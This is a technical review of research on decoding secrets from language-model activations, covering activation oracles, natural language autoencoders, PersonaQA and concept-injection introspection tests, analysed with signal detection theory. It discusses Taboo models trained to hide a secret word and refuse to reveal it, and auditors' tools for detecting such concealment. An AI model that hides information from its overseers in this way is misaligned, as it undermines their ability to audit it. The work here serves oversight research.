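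Bauer and colleagues tested their agreement filter on the same task. They drew ten answers per case from the oracle and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Without the filter, 46.6% of answers to the secret-word question were right. With it, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases remained. In 1,000 cases, the filter would keep about 183 of the 466 right answers and 11 of the 534 wrong ones. If we count keeping an answer as a "yes", the hit rate is 39% and the false-alarm rate is 2%, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about +1.2.

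A default answer can pass such a filter, because an oracle that writes "secret" ten times out of ten has perfect agreement. Torrielli and colleagues found that words copied from the question usually had less agreement than right answers, so this problem doesn't make the filter useless in their task. But every target model in both experiments had a secret, so an auditor can't tell from these results how often a word would pass the filter when the target model hides nothing.

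### Descriptions without a question

Some of the oracles' wrong answers were words from the question. A natural language autoencoder avoids this source of error because it describes activations without being given a question. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the same kind of target, using 20 Taboo versions each of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

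They gave a Taboo model and the original model, before fine-tuning, the same neutral prompt, such as a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. At each token they subtracted the original model's activation from the Taboo model's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. The autoencoder then described this difference four times, and they counted the attempt as a success if at least one description contained the secret word.

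The autoencoders had learned to describe only whole activations, so it was unclear whether they could describe differences. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tested them on combinations of activations such as "king minus man plus woman". At the best position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions mentioned the expected answer ("queen" in this example), and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. The descriptions apparently depend on which activation is subtracted from which.

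The descriptions named the secret word for most of the Taboo models. They worked best at the tokens before the user's prompt, such as the standard system prompt and the markers around it. A model's activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so all 20 prompts give the same difference at these positions. Each word's success rate there was close to either 0% or 100%, because it came from many descriptions of one vector. Within the user's prompt, success rates were mostly below 30%, but fewer models scored zero.

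Competition also affects descriptions produced without a question. At positions where the descriptions often named the word, they seldom mentioned hints or secrecy, and vice versa, except in Gemma-3-12B. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suspect that the descriptions are so short that one concept crowds out the other. A description may therefore omit the word for lack of room.

### Words said against words hidden

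A success rate measures only how often a description contains the right word. To find out how often it would contain that word anyway, Blasi Núñez and colleagues made a table with a row for each Taboo model and a column for each secret word. Each cell gives the percentage of the model's descriptions that mention the word, so the diagonal contains the hits and the other cells contain false alarms. A small invented table shows how to read it.

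| Word the model hides | Mentions of "moon" | Mentions of "book" | Mentions of "rock" |
|---|---|---|---|
| moon | **20%** | 41% | 1% |
| book | 1% | **45%** | 0% |
| rock | 1% | 39% | **12%** |

A mention of "moon" is far more informative than a mention of "book", although "moon" has less than half the hit rate. "Book" appears in 45% of the describer's descriptions when it is the secret and 40% when it isn't, a d′ of only 0.13. For "moon", the rates are 20% and 1%, a d′ of 1.5. Comparing these rates requires reading down the columns. Someone who read only along the first row would wrongly conclude that this model hides "book".

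The real table for Qwen2.5-7B has the same problem. "Book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models that hid some other word, so its high hit rate is weak evidence that the autoencoder can detect it. "Song" was also named wrongly, but less often, and false alarms for the other words were rare. These autoencoders usually begin by naming a type of text, as in "Blog-style article tone", which may explain the errors, since books and songs are types of text. The oracle for Qwen3-8B hardly ever named a listed word wrongly, so its 83% for "moon" must come from the activations.

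The scoring rule made false alarms more frequent because it counted a mention in any one of four descriptions. If the four were independent, a single description would contain "book" only about 12% of the time. An auditor who reads all four will find more of the real secrets but also get more false alarms.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues used the same table to check whether further training had improved the autoencoders. They trained on six of the secret words, rewarding descriptions that contained the right one, and tested on seven others. For Qwen2.5-7B, mentions of the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Mentions of wrong words mostly stayed below 2%, which suggests that the describer had not simply learned to mention more everyday nouns. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 2% before and after, d′ would have risen from about 0.7 to 1.7. The training removed one default word, "leaf", which had appeared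 in about 5% of descriptions of every test model, but introduced another, "snow", which appeared in 12.6% of descriptions of one test model. For Gemma-3-12B, mentions of the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

After the reward for naming the word was halved, the describer began to mention secrecy or hints in nearly 100% of its descriptions at almost every position. These mentions were accurate, since every model in the test was a Taboo model, but a describer that had learned to write about secrecy regardless of its input would have scored just as well. Testing whether the describer detects secrecy would require descriptions of models that conceal nothing.

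### Oracles that stop naming a word

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on the original model, but an auditor who has only the suspect model must train an oracle on that one. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this makes the oracle worse, even though it should get the oracle used to the activations it has to read.

The researchers made Taboo versions of Qwen3-8B for five words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book") and trained oracles on these versions' activations, using the same questions and answers as for an ordinary oracle. When the target models had learned only the game and gave hints freely, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. Counting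 close associates, such as "tree" for "leaf", raised the figures to 99%, 86% and 51%, so the differences weren't merely due to oracles choosing a related word. When the target models had learned to refuse requests for the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

These oracles read activations from the target's replies, which often contained hints, so some of their successes may be guesses based on recovered text. The hints can't explain the gap, because all three kinds of oracle read the same replies. The word wasn't missing from the activations either, since the ordinary oracle could name it.

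The word also seems to be present in the activations of the oracle that fails to name it. Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes on the oracles' activations near the last layer. When the target was giving hints, the probes identified which of the five words it was hiding about 93% of the time, against 20% by chance. However, the probes could have been recognising some other trace of each target model instead of its word. More convincingly, when they removed the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23 of the oracle, the probability of the missing word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3 (from 0.25 to 0.73 for "flag"). The oracle must therefore still have had access to the word, and the changes in those layers had kept it out of the answer.

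Agreement among samples would probably not expose this failure, because the oracle would mostly repeat its top answer whether or not it was correct. When the "leaf" oracle read hints from a model hiding "leaf", its top answer had an average probability of 0.86, about the same as the ordinary oracle's 0.80. But the probability of "leaf" was only 0.28, compared with 0.63 for the ordinary oracle.

In a further test, one target model hid both "leaf" and "moon". The average probabilities when it was giving hints were as follows.

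| Oracle trained on | Probability of "leaf" | Probability of "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| A model hiding "leaf" | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| A model hiding "moon" | 0.069 | 0.143 |

Bersia and Gaintseva state that each oracle gives its own training word a lower probability than the other word. That is true of the "leaf" oracle, but the "moon" oracle still gives "moon" the higher probability. As with "book", it is more useful to compare the oracles on the same word, down each column. Compared with the ordinary oracle, the "leaf" oracle gives "leaf" about four fifths less probability and "moon" a quarter less. The "moon" oracle gives "moon" less than half as much probability and "leaf" no less. So each oracle does have a blind spot for its own training word, but this is hard to see because the ordinary oracle strongly favors "moon" to begin with.

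The cause is still uncertain. The oracle may simply have learned to ignore "leaf", because every activation it trained on contained a trace of the word and "leaf" was never the right answer to a question. The oracle is unlikely to have inherited the target's tendency to hide its secret word, since Bersia and Gaintseva describe each oracle as a set of changes to the unaltered Qwen3-8B. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret also lost some accuracy, perhaps because they had learned to ignore whatever the Taboo models have in common. If oracles do learn to ignore such constant features, the problem is not specific to secrets, and an oracle trained on a model that flatters every user might become worse at reporting flattery.

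## Invented personas: open questions succeed where yes/no questions fail

Oracles identify a secret word more often when they choose from a list than when they answer freely, as detection theory predicts. PersonaQA, a test about fictional people, produced the opposite result in the target models themselves. After training on texts about 100 invented people, the models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about those people but about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts, where guessing gives 50%.

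### Why researchers invented people

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaQA because decoders could pass the older tests by recovering only the input text from the activations. On factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, a LatentQA decoder for Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%, and so did the ordinary model when given the text and the question but no activations. With a Ministral model, the decoder scored 61% and the ordinary model 68%. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. When Llama answered from these reconstructions, it did about as well as the decoder on most kinds of question.

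Invented people make this much harder, because the text contains only a name and the decoder has no prior information about the person. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the test, since the original is not public. They had Claude Sonnet 4 invent 100 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. At first these attributes suited the names. Ahmed Hassan, for example, came from Egypt and liked koshari. They then shuffled each attribute across the 100 people, so Ahmed Hassan came from Italy and liked jollof rice. A decoder that guesses the attributes from the name will therefore usually be wrong.

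Claude was then told to write 250 short biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and to include every attribute word for word. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B on these 50,000 texts. In each training example, the user's message gave only a name, and the model learned to reply with one of that person's texts.

To test a decoder, the researchers had the fine-tuned model read "My name is Maria Silva" and recorded its activations at every token. They then asked the decoder either an open question ("What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?") or a yes/no question ("Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?"). Half of the yes/no questions suggested the true answer and half suggested a false one. The decoder had been trained only on activations from the original model, so its training data included nothing about these invented people.

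### What 80% on open questions implies

Often only three to five of the 100 people share a given value, so each attribute has roughly 25 values. By the formula for m candidates, a model that picks the right one of 25 values in 80% of cases has a d′ of about 2.9. Without bias, it should get 93% of the yes/no questions right. The exact number of values hardly matters, since 20 would give 92% and 33 would give 93%. Even if the model had narrowed every question to two possible answers, choosing correctly 80% of the time would still imply 72% on yes/no questions.

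In the other direction, an unbiased yes/no score of 55% corresponds to a d′ of 0.25, and a model with that d′ would choose correctly among 25 values about 6% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the models' knowledge of the personas is brittle and "may not be robustly represented" in their activations. If this means that the models hold only weak evidence about each person, the open scores contradict it, because when a model correctly answers "hockey", its activations at that point must have favoured hockey over some two dozen alternatives. The claim is true if it means that the models can use the knowledge in one format but not in another, but then it restates the result without explaining it.

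A narrower version of the suggestion may well be right. The decoder reads activations from "My name is Maria Silva", not from a question about sport. A model doesn't have to retrieve six facts about a person as soon as it processes her name, and it may retrieve the sport only when asked about it. The fact would then be hard to find in the activations the decoder gets, no matter how well the weights store it.

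The decoders' open scores fit this reading. For the open-weight models, accuracy was about 14% with the full training mix and about 5% for an untrained copy of the model, close to the 4% expected from a random guess among 25 values. So the name alone brings up some of the facts, but apparently not many. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on a related dataset with enough examples per value to do so, and the probes reached only 25%, so 80% is probably the wrong ceiling for a decoder in this test. *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles*, a post about a much smaller decoder for Qwen3-8B, reports that priming the text the activations came from raised that decoder's open accuracy from 6.8% to 11.5%.

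The decoders show the usual pattern of higher scores on yes/no questions than on open ones, and only the target models show the reverse. An open score of 14% among 25 values implies a d′ of about 0.7 and an unbiased yes/no score of 64%. The full oracle for Qwen3-8B scored 69% on the yes/no version, according to the original paper's figure as cited in the steering-vector post. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% of the open questions correctly, which would correspond to a yes/no score of 78%.

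### Bias, missing practice or interference

An extremely biased criterion could produce the target models' 55% accuracy. With a d′ of 2.9, accuracy falls that low when c is about 2.7 or −2.7. At 2.7, a model says "yes" to about a tenth of the true suggestions and almost none of the false ones. At −2.7, it says "yes" to nearly all the true suggestions and about nine tenths of the false ones.

Biases of this size do occur. The oracle that Bauer and colleagues tested on sycophancy must have had a criterion near 3. The bias here could go in either direction, since the fine-tuning texts only affirm things about these people, while the original models may be inclined to answer "no" about strangers. Any strong bias brings accuracy close to 50%, so the similar scores of the three models don't rule it out. But Karvonen and colleagues report only accuracy for these questions, without hit rates, false-alarm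 rates or an AUC, so the published results don't show whether the models were biased.

The models may instead have lacked practice with yes/no questions. Their training texts state facts and never ask whether a fact is true. Some of the texts are interviews, but in the template that Karvonen and colleagues print, each answer supplies an attribute rather than confirming or rejecting one. To answer the yes/no question, a model that has learned to continue from "Maria Silva" to "hockey" must still retrieve the sport, compare it with the one suggested, and turn the result into "Yes" or "No" before it writes its first word. Models can do this with facts from their original training, but those facts appeared in many kinds of sentence.

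Comparing the decoders gives some indirect support for this. On all four target models, oracles trained with the full mix clearly outperformed oracles trained only on LatentQA in the yes/no version of PersonaQA, and only the full mix includes the yes/no classification questions. But the full mix also adds text prediction, and scores on open-ended questions rose too on the open-weight models, so practice with yes/no questions can't explain all of the improvement.

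The suggested attribute may also interfere with retrieval, so that a model can retrieve the fact from the name but not from the name and an attribute together. This is only partly similar to the experiments in which people recalled words they had failed to recognise. In those experiments, the recognition test left out a cue that the recall test supplied, whereas "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?" keeps the name and the topic and only adds a word.

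Word order is also evidence against interference, because later words can't affect earlier activations. The two questions are almost the same through the word "sport", so "hockey" comes too late to stop the model from retrieving the answer at that point. Interference remains possible if the model retrieves the answer only at the end of the question, just before it answers. By then, "hockey" may have activated information about the three to five people who do like hockey, along with other information about the game. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this.

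Finally, evidence shared by all candidates could contribute to the drop from 93% to 55%, but it would have to make up more than 99% of the variance to cause all of it.

### A measurement that would decide

The most informative step would be to record the target model's "Yes" logit minus its "No" logit for every combination of person and sport. With 25 sports, this gives 2,500 scores, 100 of them for true statements. If the knowledge is intact and only the criterion for answering "yes" is off, the AUC should be about 0.98. If the yes/no question draws on as little information as the 55% result suggests, the AUC should be about 0.57. A constant preference for "yes" or "no" could not explain an AUC that low.

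The AUC could also be low because the model says "yes" more readily about some people, or about popular sports. Subtracting each person's and each sport's average score from the grid removes both tendencies. If the true statements then stand out, the scores did contain the fact, but unrelated differences hid it.

If they don't, a forced-choice question would distinguish lack of practice from interference. "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey or tennis?" mentions the attribute, as the yes/no question does, but the model answers by writing a sport, as it did in training. With a d′ of 2.9, it should be right 98% of the time if the researcher asks in both orders to cancel any preference for the first option. A score near 98% would mean that the model has trouble turning a known fact into "Yes" or "No", while a score near 50% would mean that mentioning the attribute is enough to prevent it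 from recalling the fact.

On current evidence, bias and lack of practice both seem more likely than interference. Both could be true, because a model that can't do the comparison still has to answer, and may well give the same word every time.

### Decoders that beat their targets

On yes/no questions, the oracles for Qwen and Llama did better than the fine-tuned models whose activations they read. For Qwen3-8B, the oracle scored 69% and the fine-tuned model about 55%. Karvonen and colleagues call this surprising and report that it held for several hyperparameter settings. They suggest that oracles may access information that the target model can't easily use in certain formats.

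The lead may be smaller than it appears. In *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles*, the published oracle for Qwen3-8B still gets 60% of the yes/no questions right without any activations. According to the post, its yes/no scores are not directly comparable with the paper's 69%, probably because a bug makes the cases with the answer "no" vary between runs. Taken at face value, though, the two figures would mean that the activations add only nine points. They would also mean that an oracle with no access to the facts does better than a model that learned them, which is easier to believe if that model has a strong bias than if it is merely uncertain.

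It isn't clear how an oracle could reach 60% from the question alone. Stereotypes can't help much, because the shuffling broke the link between names and attributes, but the popularity of each value might. If the false suggestions were drawn evenly from the list of values, popular values like football would appear more often in true suggestions than in false ones, and an oracle could gain a few points by accepting them and rejecting rare ones like fencing. The smaller decoder in the post dropped to chance without activations, so if the questions do contain such a clue, not every decoder uses it.

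Karvonen and colleagues warn elsewhere that an oracle may report its own inference instead of the target's. An oracle can infer little from a name with shuffled attributes, so whatever the activations add beyond the 60% probably comes from the target model. This still doesn't show that the oracle can use information the target cannot. If the target is only biased, the information is present in its logits and a better threshold would recover it. The oracle has also had practice with yes/no questions that the target lacked. And when the oracle answers, the target has read only "My name is Maria Silva", so the word "hockey" can't have interfered with the target's activations. We would expect the oracle to lead under all three explanations, so its lead doesn't help us choose between them.

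### What the learning rate moves

The decoder's training can also change the gap between yes/no and open-ended scores. Changing the learning rate for the Claude Haiku 3.5 oracles raised one score and lowered the other. If both scores depended only on one sensitivity, they would rise and fall together, so something else must also have changed, such as the criterion, the strength of the default answers or the skill at one kind of question.

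Karvonen and colleagues chose one learning rate for Claude based on tasks like those in training and some unreported tests. They note that this rate was not the best for classification, which explains why the Claude oracle did rather poorly there. They expect their qualitative results to hold at other rates, though some of the numbers would change. The 35% on open PersonaQA questions therefore depends on a learning rate chosen as a compromise. It is also hard to compare with the 14% for the open-weight models, because for Claude the researchers retrained all of the oracle's weights instead of a small add-on, overwrote the placeholder activations instead of adding to them, and used a single layer of the target.

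The oracles for Gemma-2-9B were steadier. With the full training mix, their scores on four tests stayed fairly stable as the learning rate varied by a factor of 100, and suffered only at the highest rate tried. Oracles trained on LatentQA alone were much less stable. On the forced choice between "Male" and "Female", the best learning rate gave 91% and the second best 65%. That 26-point difference, from changing only the learning rate, is larger than many of the gaps between question forms that researchers would like to attribute to the activations' contents. Training several decoders on the same target at different learning rates, and asking each of them both kinds of question, would show how much of such a gap persists across learning rates.

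## Injected concepts: models that notice a change but misname it

A researcher can ask the target model about its own activations instead of training a decoder. Scoring the answers requires knowing what the activations contain, which was uncertain in PersonaQA. Concept injection avoids this problem because the researcher chooses a concept and adds it to the activations. The researcher then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought (a yes/no question) and, if so, what the thought is about (an open question). Models often answer the yes/no question correctly but name the wrong concept.

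### Adding a concept to the activations

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced the method with Anthropic's Claude models. To make a vector for "dust", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust." and recorded the activation just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with other words in place of "dust", which leaves roughly what is specific to dust. During the test, the software adds this vector v to the activations h at one layer:

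h′ = h + α · v,

where α sets the strength. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and will do so on half of the trials. The injection begins just before the words "Trial 1" and continues while the model writes its reply.

Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes replies in which the model only noticed its own odd output. In one such reply, the model first said there was no injection, then described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters" and changed its answer. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed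 to detect one.

The 20% combines detection and naming, so it isn't a hit rate for the yes/no question. Lindsey's test with random vectors hints that a model can detect a change but misname it. When he made these vectors very strong, Opus 4.1 reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials and called it "mirror" or "Pennsylvania", among other words. The model was right that something had changed, but it probably invented the names, since a random vector has no known meaning.

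He also considered two ways a "yes" could be misleading. An injection might make the model agree with anything, so he injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no". The rate of "yes" answers did not rise. The model might also claim a detection because that gives it an opening to talk about the concept, so he added an instruction to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

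### 821 concepts and mostly one wrong answer

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected each of Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 more at many layers and strengths, running 61,575 trials on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama. Claude 3 Haiku graded the replies, and the detection and naming rates below cover only coherent replies.

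| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Highest rate of correct naming | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| "Yes" without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

For Qwen's yes/no answers, the hit rate is 0.539. The false-alarm rate is zero, so it needs the log-linear correction, which turns 0 out of 30 into 0.5 out of 31, or 1.6%. This gives

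d′ = z(0.539) − z(0.016) = 0.10 + 2.14 ≈ 2.2

c = −½ (0.10 − 2.14) ≈ +1.0.

Qwen therefore separates trials with an injection from trials without one quite well, and is biased towards answering "no". However, d′ and c both depend heavily on the correction. With no false alarms in 30 controls, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%, which would make d′ 1.4 and c 0.6. If the true rate is one in a thousand, d′ is 3.2 and c is 1.5. Repeating the test with 300 controls and no false alarms would raise the estimate of d′ to 3.0 even if the model had not changed. The 53.9% hit rate is also the best of 15 layers, and the rate at layer 80 was only 3.6%.

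The wrong names vary little. Of the 4,733 that Qwen gave, 3,542 were "apple". "Dog" came second, with 6%. When Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen to name a word, without any injection, "apple" had a probability of 97%, so it looks like a default answer of the kind that decoders give. But the default depends on the situation. "Apple" had a probability of only 2.4% when they asked for a random word, and never more than 0.014% at any layer when they used the injection prompt without an injection. Llama hardly ever names "apple" when asked for a word, yet "apple" was also its most common wrong name. "Apple" and "elephant" were also the most common false alarms in one of Lindsey's models, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals, even though no vector had been injected.

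Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models can detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They argue that if detection drew on the content, wrong names would resemble the injected concept, but the models' wrong names tend to be concrete, pleasant and common words whatever the concept.

This argument is weaker than it appears, because they instructed Claude to count any related word as correct, such as "cold" for "snow". The 13.9% therefore includes near misses, and the remaining wrong names were almost by definition unrelated to the concept. A strong default such as "apple" can also hide evidence for the right word, as in the earlier example of a choice among 20 words. Testing whether Qwen has such evidence would require checking whether "snow" is a more probable answer when snow is injected than when another concept is.

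### Changing the name without changing the detection

Lederman and Mahowald's other experiments test more directly whether detection and naming can vary separately. In the original prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." They replaced this with the concept's name, such as "Bread.", which made the transcript look odd and gave away the answer. Even so, the models never claimed to detect an injection when there was none. With an injection, Qwen's correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points (from 6.1% to 23.8%) and its detection by up to 11.4 points (from 22.7% to 34.1%). Naming rose more than detection at every layer in both models.

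The result shows that the models can take the name from the text, but it reveals little about what they could read from their activations. A model would score well by detecting a change and then naming the oddest word in the conversation, because that word was always the right answer. A better control would put "Bread." in the transcript while injecting a different concept.

In the next experiment, the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, so the vector no longer affected the activations while Qwen wrote its reply. Detection hardly changed, but with injections from layer 50 onwards, the replies mentioned the concept much less often. A vector for "snow" makes a model more likely to write "snow" in any context, so some of the correct names in the main experiment seem to come from this direct effect on the wording. With injections at layers 20 to 40, stopping early didn't significantly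 change how often the replies mentioned the concept, so the direct effect doesn't explain every correct name.

The timing of the answers also fits this account. The detection claim was often clear from the first word of a reply. "Apple" and other wrong names appeared about 12 words in. Correct names came later, after about 43 words when the injection was at layer 35. Qwen appears to output "yes" first and then a default name, unless the continuing injection overrides the default.

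### Evidence of "yes" in trials answered "no"

Qwen may detect an injection even when it answers that there was none. Lederman and Mahowald looked for signs of this with the logit lens, a technique that applies a model's final word-prediction step to an earlier layer to show which word the model would predict if processing ended there. In trials where the model coherently answered "no", the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. An appendix gives a much larger factor of a million or more. The ratio fell again in the last layers. On ordinary questions whose answer is "no", the same injections lowered the ratio instead.

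Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found the same pattern in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then asked about the injection. The model could detect the concept only through the stored results of that exchange, which it uses when processing later text. After an injection, the logit lens showed a probability near 100% for "yes" around layer 60 of 64, but the probability in the model's final output was 0.3%, compared with 0.2% without an injection.

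The output depended on the prompt. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the average probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. If we treat these probabilities as hit and false-alarm rates, d′ rises from about 0.1 to 2.2 and c falls from 2.8 to 1.3. A lower criterion alone would not have raised d′, so the document seems to have both lowered the criterion and helped the information reach the output. In Llama-3.3-70B, however, the same document raised the false-alarm rate to 97% and reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

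### Does an injection push every answer towards "yes"?

A low false-alarm rate without an injection shows only that the injection changes the answer. It could do this by making the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Victor Godet raised this objection in *Introspection or confusion?* after testing several small models, the largest being Mistral 22B. He asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, separately, whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3. As he increased the injection strength, the "Yes" logit rose relative to the "No" logit in the same way for both questions.

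Godet argues that an injection adds noise, which weakens any confident answer, so a model that is sure of "no" moves towards even odds whatever the question. He also points out that counting "yes" answers, as Lindsey's control did, can hide this effect. If the control question starts further from "yes", then at some injection strengths the model will say "yes" to the injection question and "no" to the control, even though both scores have moved equally.

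The same weakness affects part of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' evidence. The injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% on the detection question, but by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with obvious answers. The rise on the detection question is a shift of about 4.4 in logits. On a factual question, the same shift would raise a "yes" probability of 0.01% to 0.8%, which they would have seen, but it would raise a probability of one in a million to only 0.008%, which is too small to notice.

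The more informative controls are four questions that the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The model's answers to these start closer to even odds, and the injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points. In several of the prompts, these answers shifted more than the answer to the detection question did. But replacing the concept vector with random noise of the same size had almost no effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any disturbance would have the same effect.

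Lederman and Mahowald tried controls that resemble the detection question more closely. They told Qwen that on half of the trials a researcher could give it the feeling of having hands, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. In another version, they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind.

| Question put to Qwen3-235B during an injection | "Yes" | Setting |
|---|---|---|
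| Do you detect an injected thought? | 53.9% | Layer 30, average over strengths |
| Do you have hands you can feel? | 29% | Layer 30, strength 6 |
| Is Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind? | 16.3% | Layer 30, strength 6 |
| Do you have a special interest in fruits? | 22.7% | Average over layers and strengths |
| Do snakes have eyelids? | 2.9% | Average over layers and strengths |
| Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | 0.4% | Average over layers and strengths |

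The factual questions show little sign of a general bias, and the one about fruit may be another effect of the apple default. But the questions about hands and the cow show that the prompt format combined with an injection produces many false claims. If we use the 29% as the false-alarm rate instead of the corrected 1.6%, the separation falls from 2.2 standard deviations to about 0.65. Using the rate from the cow question gives about 1.1. These comparisons are rough because the settings differ and the questions may have different starting points.

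The starting point also matters for Godet's objection. The rates of 53.9% and 29% differ by only about one logit, so an equal shift would explain both if the question about hands starts one logit further from "yes". Lederman and Mahowald used the logit lens on the ordinary factual questions and found movement away from "yes", which is good evidence against a bias that affects all questions. They report no such measurement for the prompts about hands or the cow, so a bias specific to this kind of prompt remains possible.

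They withdrew one claim after running another control. While under injection, Qwen often reported an injected thought in another model whose conversation it was shown. At many layers it did this as often as it reported one in itself, so its reports at those layers aren't evidence of detection. At early layers it reported one in itself much more often, and in an earlier version of the paper they took this as a sign of direct access. But the question about the other model came in a longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, its reports about itself became as rare as those about the other model.

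*Introspection or entropy?* extends Godet's test to 14 open models. On average, an injection moved the logits no further towards "yes" on the detection question than on factual ones. This average is misleading because it combines large differences in both directions, from +4.1 logits in one model to −2.8 in another. The best predictor of a shift was the model's answer before the injection, as confident "yes" and "no" answers both moved towards even odds. In Qwen3-235B, the shifts on the two kinds of question were only weakly correlated, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that the shifts differ in this model.

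The same study also tested naming with a yes/no question. The researcher asked each model whether it detected an injected thought about a particular word, such as "oceans", and injected either the vector for that word or one for a very different concept. The right vector did not raise the "yes" score significantly more than the wrong one in any of the 14 models. A bias towards "no" cannot explain this, because the test uses logits, and neither can a preference for "apple", because the question supplies the word. This is better evidence for content-agnostic detection than the models' wrong names are, although the averages include many layers and injection strengths at which the models may not have detected anything.

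### What a correlation of 0.999 means

The closest match between shifts on a detection question and on control questions comes from *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), which tested Llama 3.1 8B. Without an injection, the "YES" logit was 3.96 below the "NO" logit on the detection question. The strongest injection at the first layer raised "YES" by 3.19 relative to "NO", so the model still favoured "NO". The same injection produced a shift of 3.22 on control questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

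Such a high correlation shows that the model's "yes" reflects a bias and not the injection. If the model were reporting the injection, the detection score should change while the control score stayed the same. When both change together, the detection question tells us no more than an irrelevant question would. Before this correction, the results looked excellent, with the detection score above its own baseline in 97.3% of trials after the strongest injection.

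Hahami and colleagues correctly conclude that a general shift explains the apparent detection. The evidence for this is that the difference between the shifts was close to zero, at −0.01 logits on average. The correlation doesn't establish it, because two shifts would also correlate perfectly if one were always twice as large as the other, and then the detection question would carry extra information. These figures are also averages over ten concepts and could hide differences among them. A reader who replied to Godet's post with tests on Gemma 2 models found that the results for the two questions differed clearly for "sandwich" and much less for "water".

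The injection can still leave usable information in the model. Hahami and colleagues showed the model ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which one it was. At the best layer and strength, the model chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A push towards "yes" can't help with this question, because the answer is a number. They also moved the injection through all ten positions to cancel any preference for a particular one.

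By the formula for m candidates, 88% accuracy in choosing among ten implies a d′ of nearly 3, which is enough for about 92% accuracy on unbiased yes/no questions. Yet the yes/no answers showed no sign of detection after the control was subtracted. As in forced-choice theory, comparing the sentences cancels any effect the injection has on all answers. The model succeeded only when the injection was in the first few layers, and it performed at chance beyond layer 8.

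Godet ran a similar test with five sentences and changed his mind. He now suggests that small models can locate an injection, and that the difficulty is getting them to put it into words. In Llama 3.1 8B, a constant reluctance to say "yes" can't explain this difficulty, because it would have left a difference between the logit shifts on the two questions. When answering the yes/no question, the model seems not to use information that it does use when choosing between sentences, which is one of the explanations left open for PersonaQA.

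### Choosing the concept from a list

A list of concepts should similarly help the model name the injected concept, and it excludes "apple". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected the vector for one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removed it, and asked the model to pick the concept's number from a randomly ordered list. They read the probabilities at layer 62, before the signal weakens. The first column below gives their figures for six of the concepts when the prompt included the document on introspection. The second is calculated from the average rates they report.

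| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen when another concept was injected |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 36% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 24% |
| Love | 38.9% | 0.6% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| Death | 5.9% | 11% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

"Programming" and "truth" are the default answers for this list, as "book" was for the Taboo words, so a choice of "love" is stronger evidence despite its lower score. For "bread" and "death", the choices show no sign of the injected concept.

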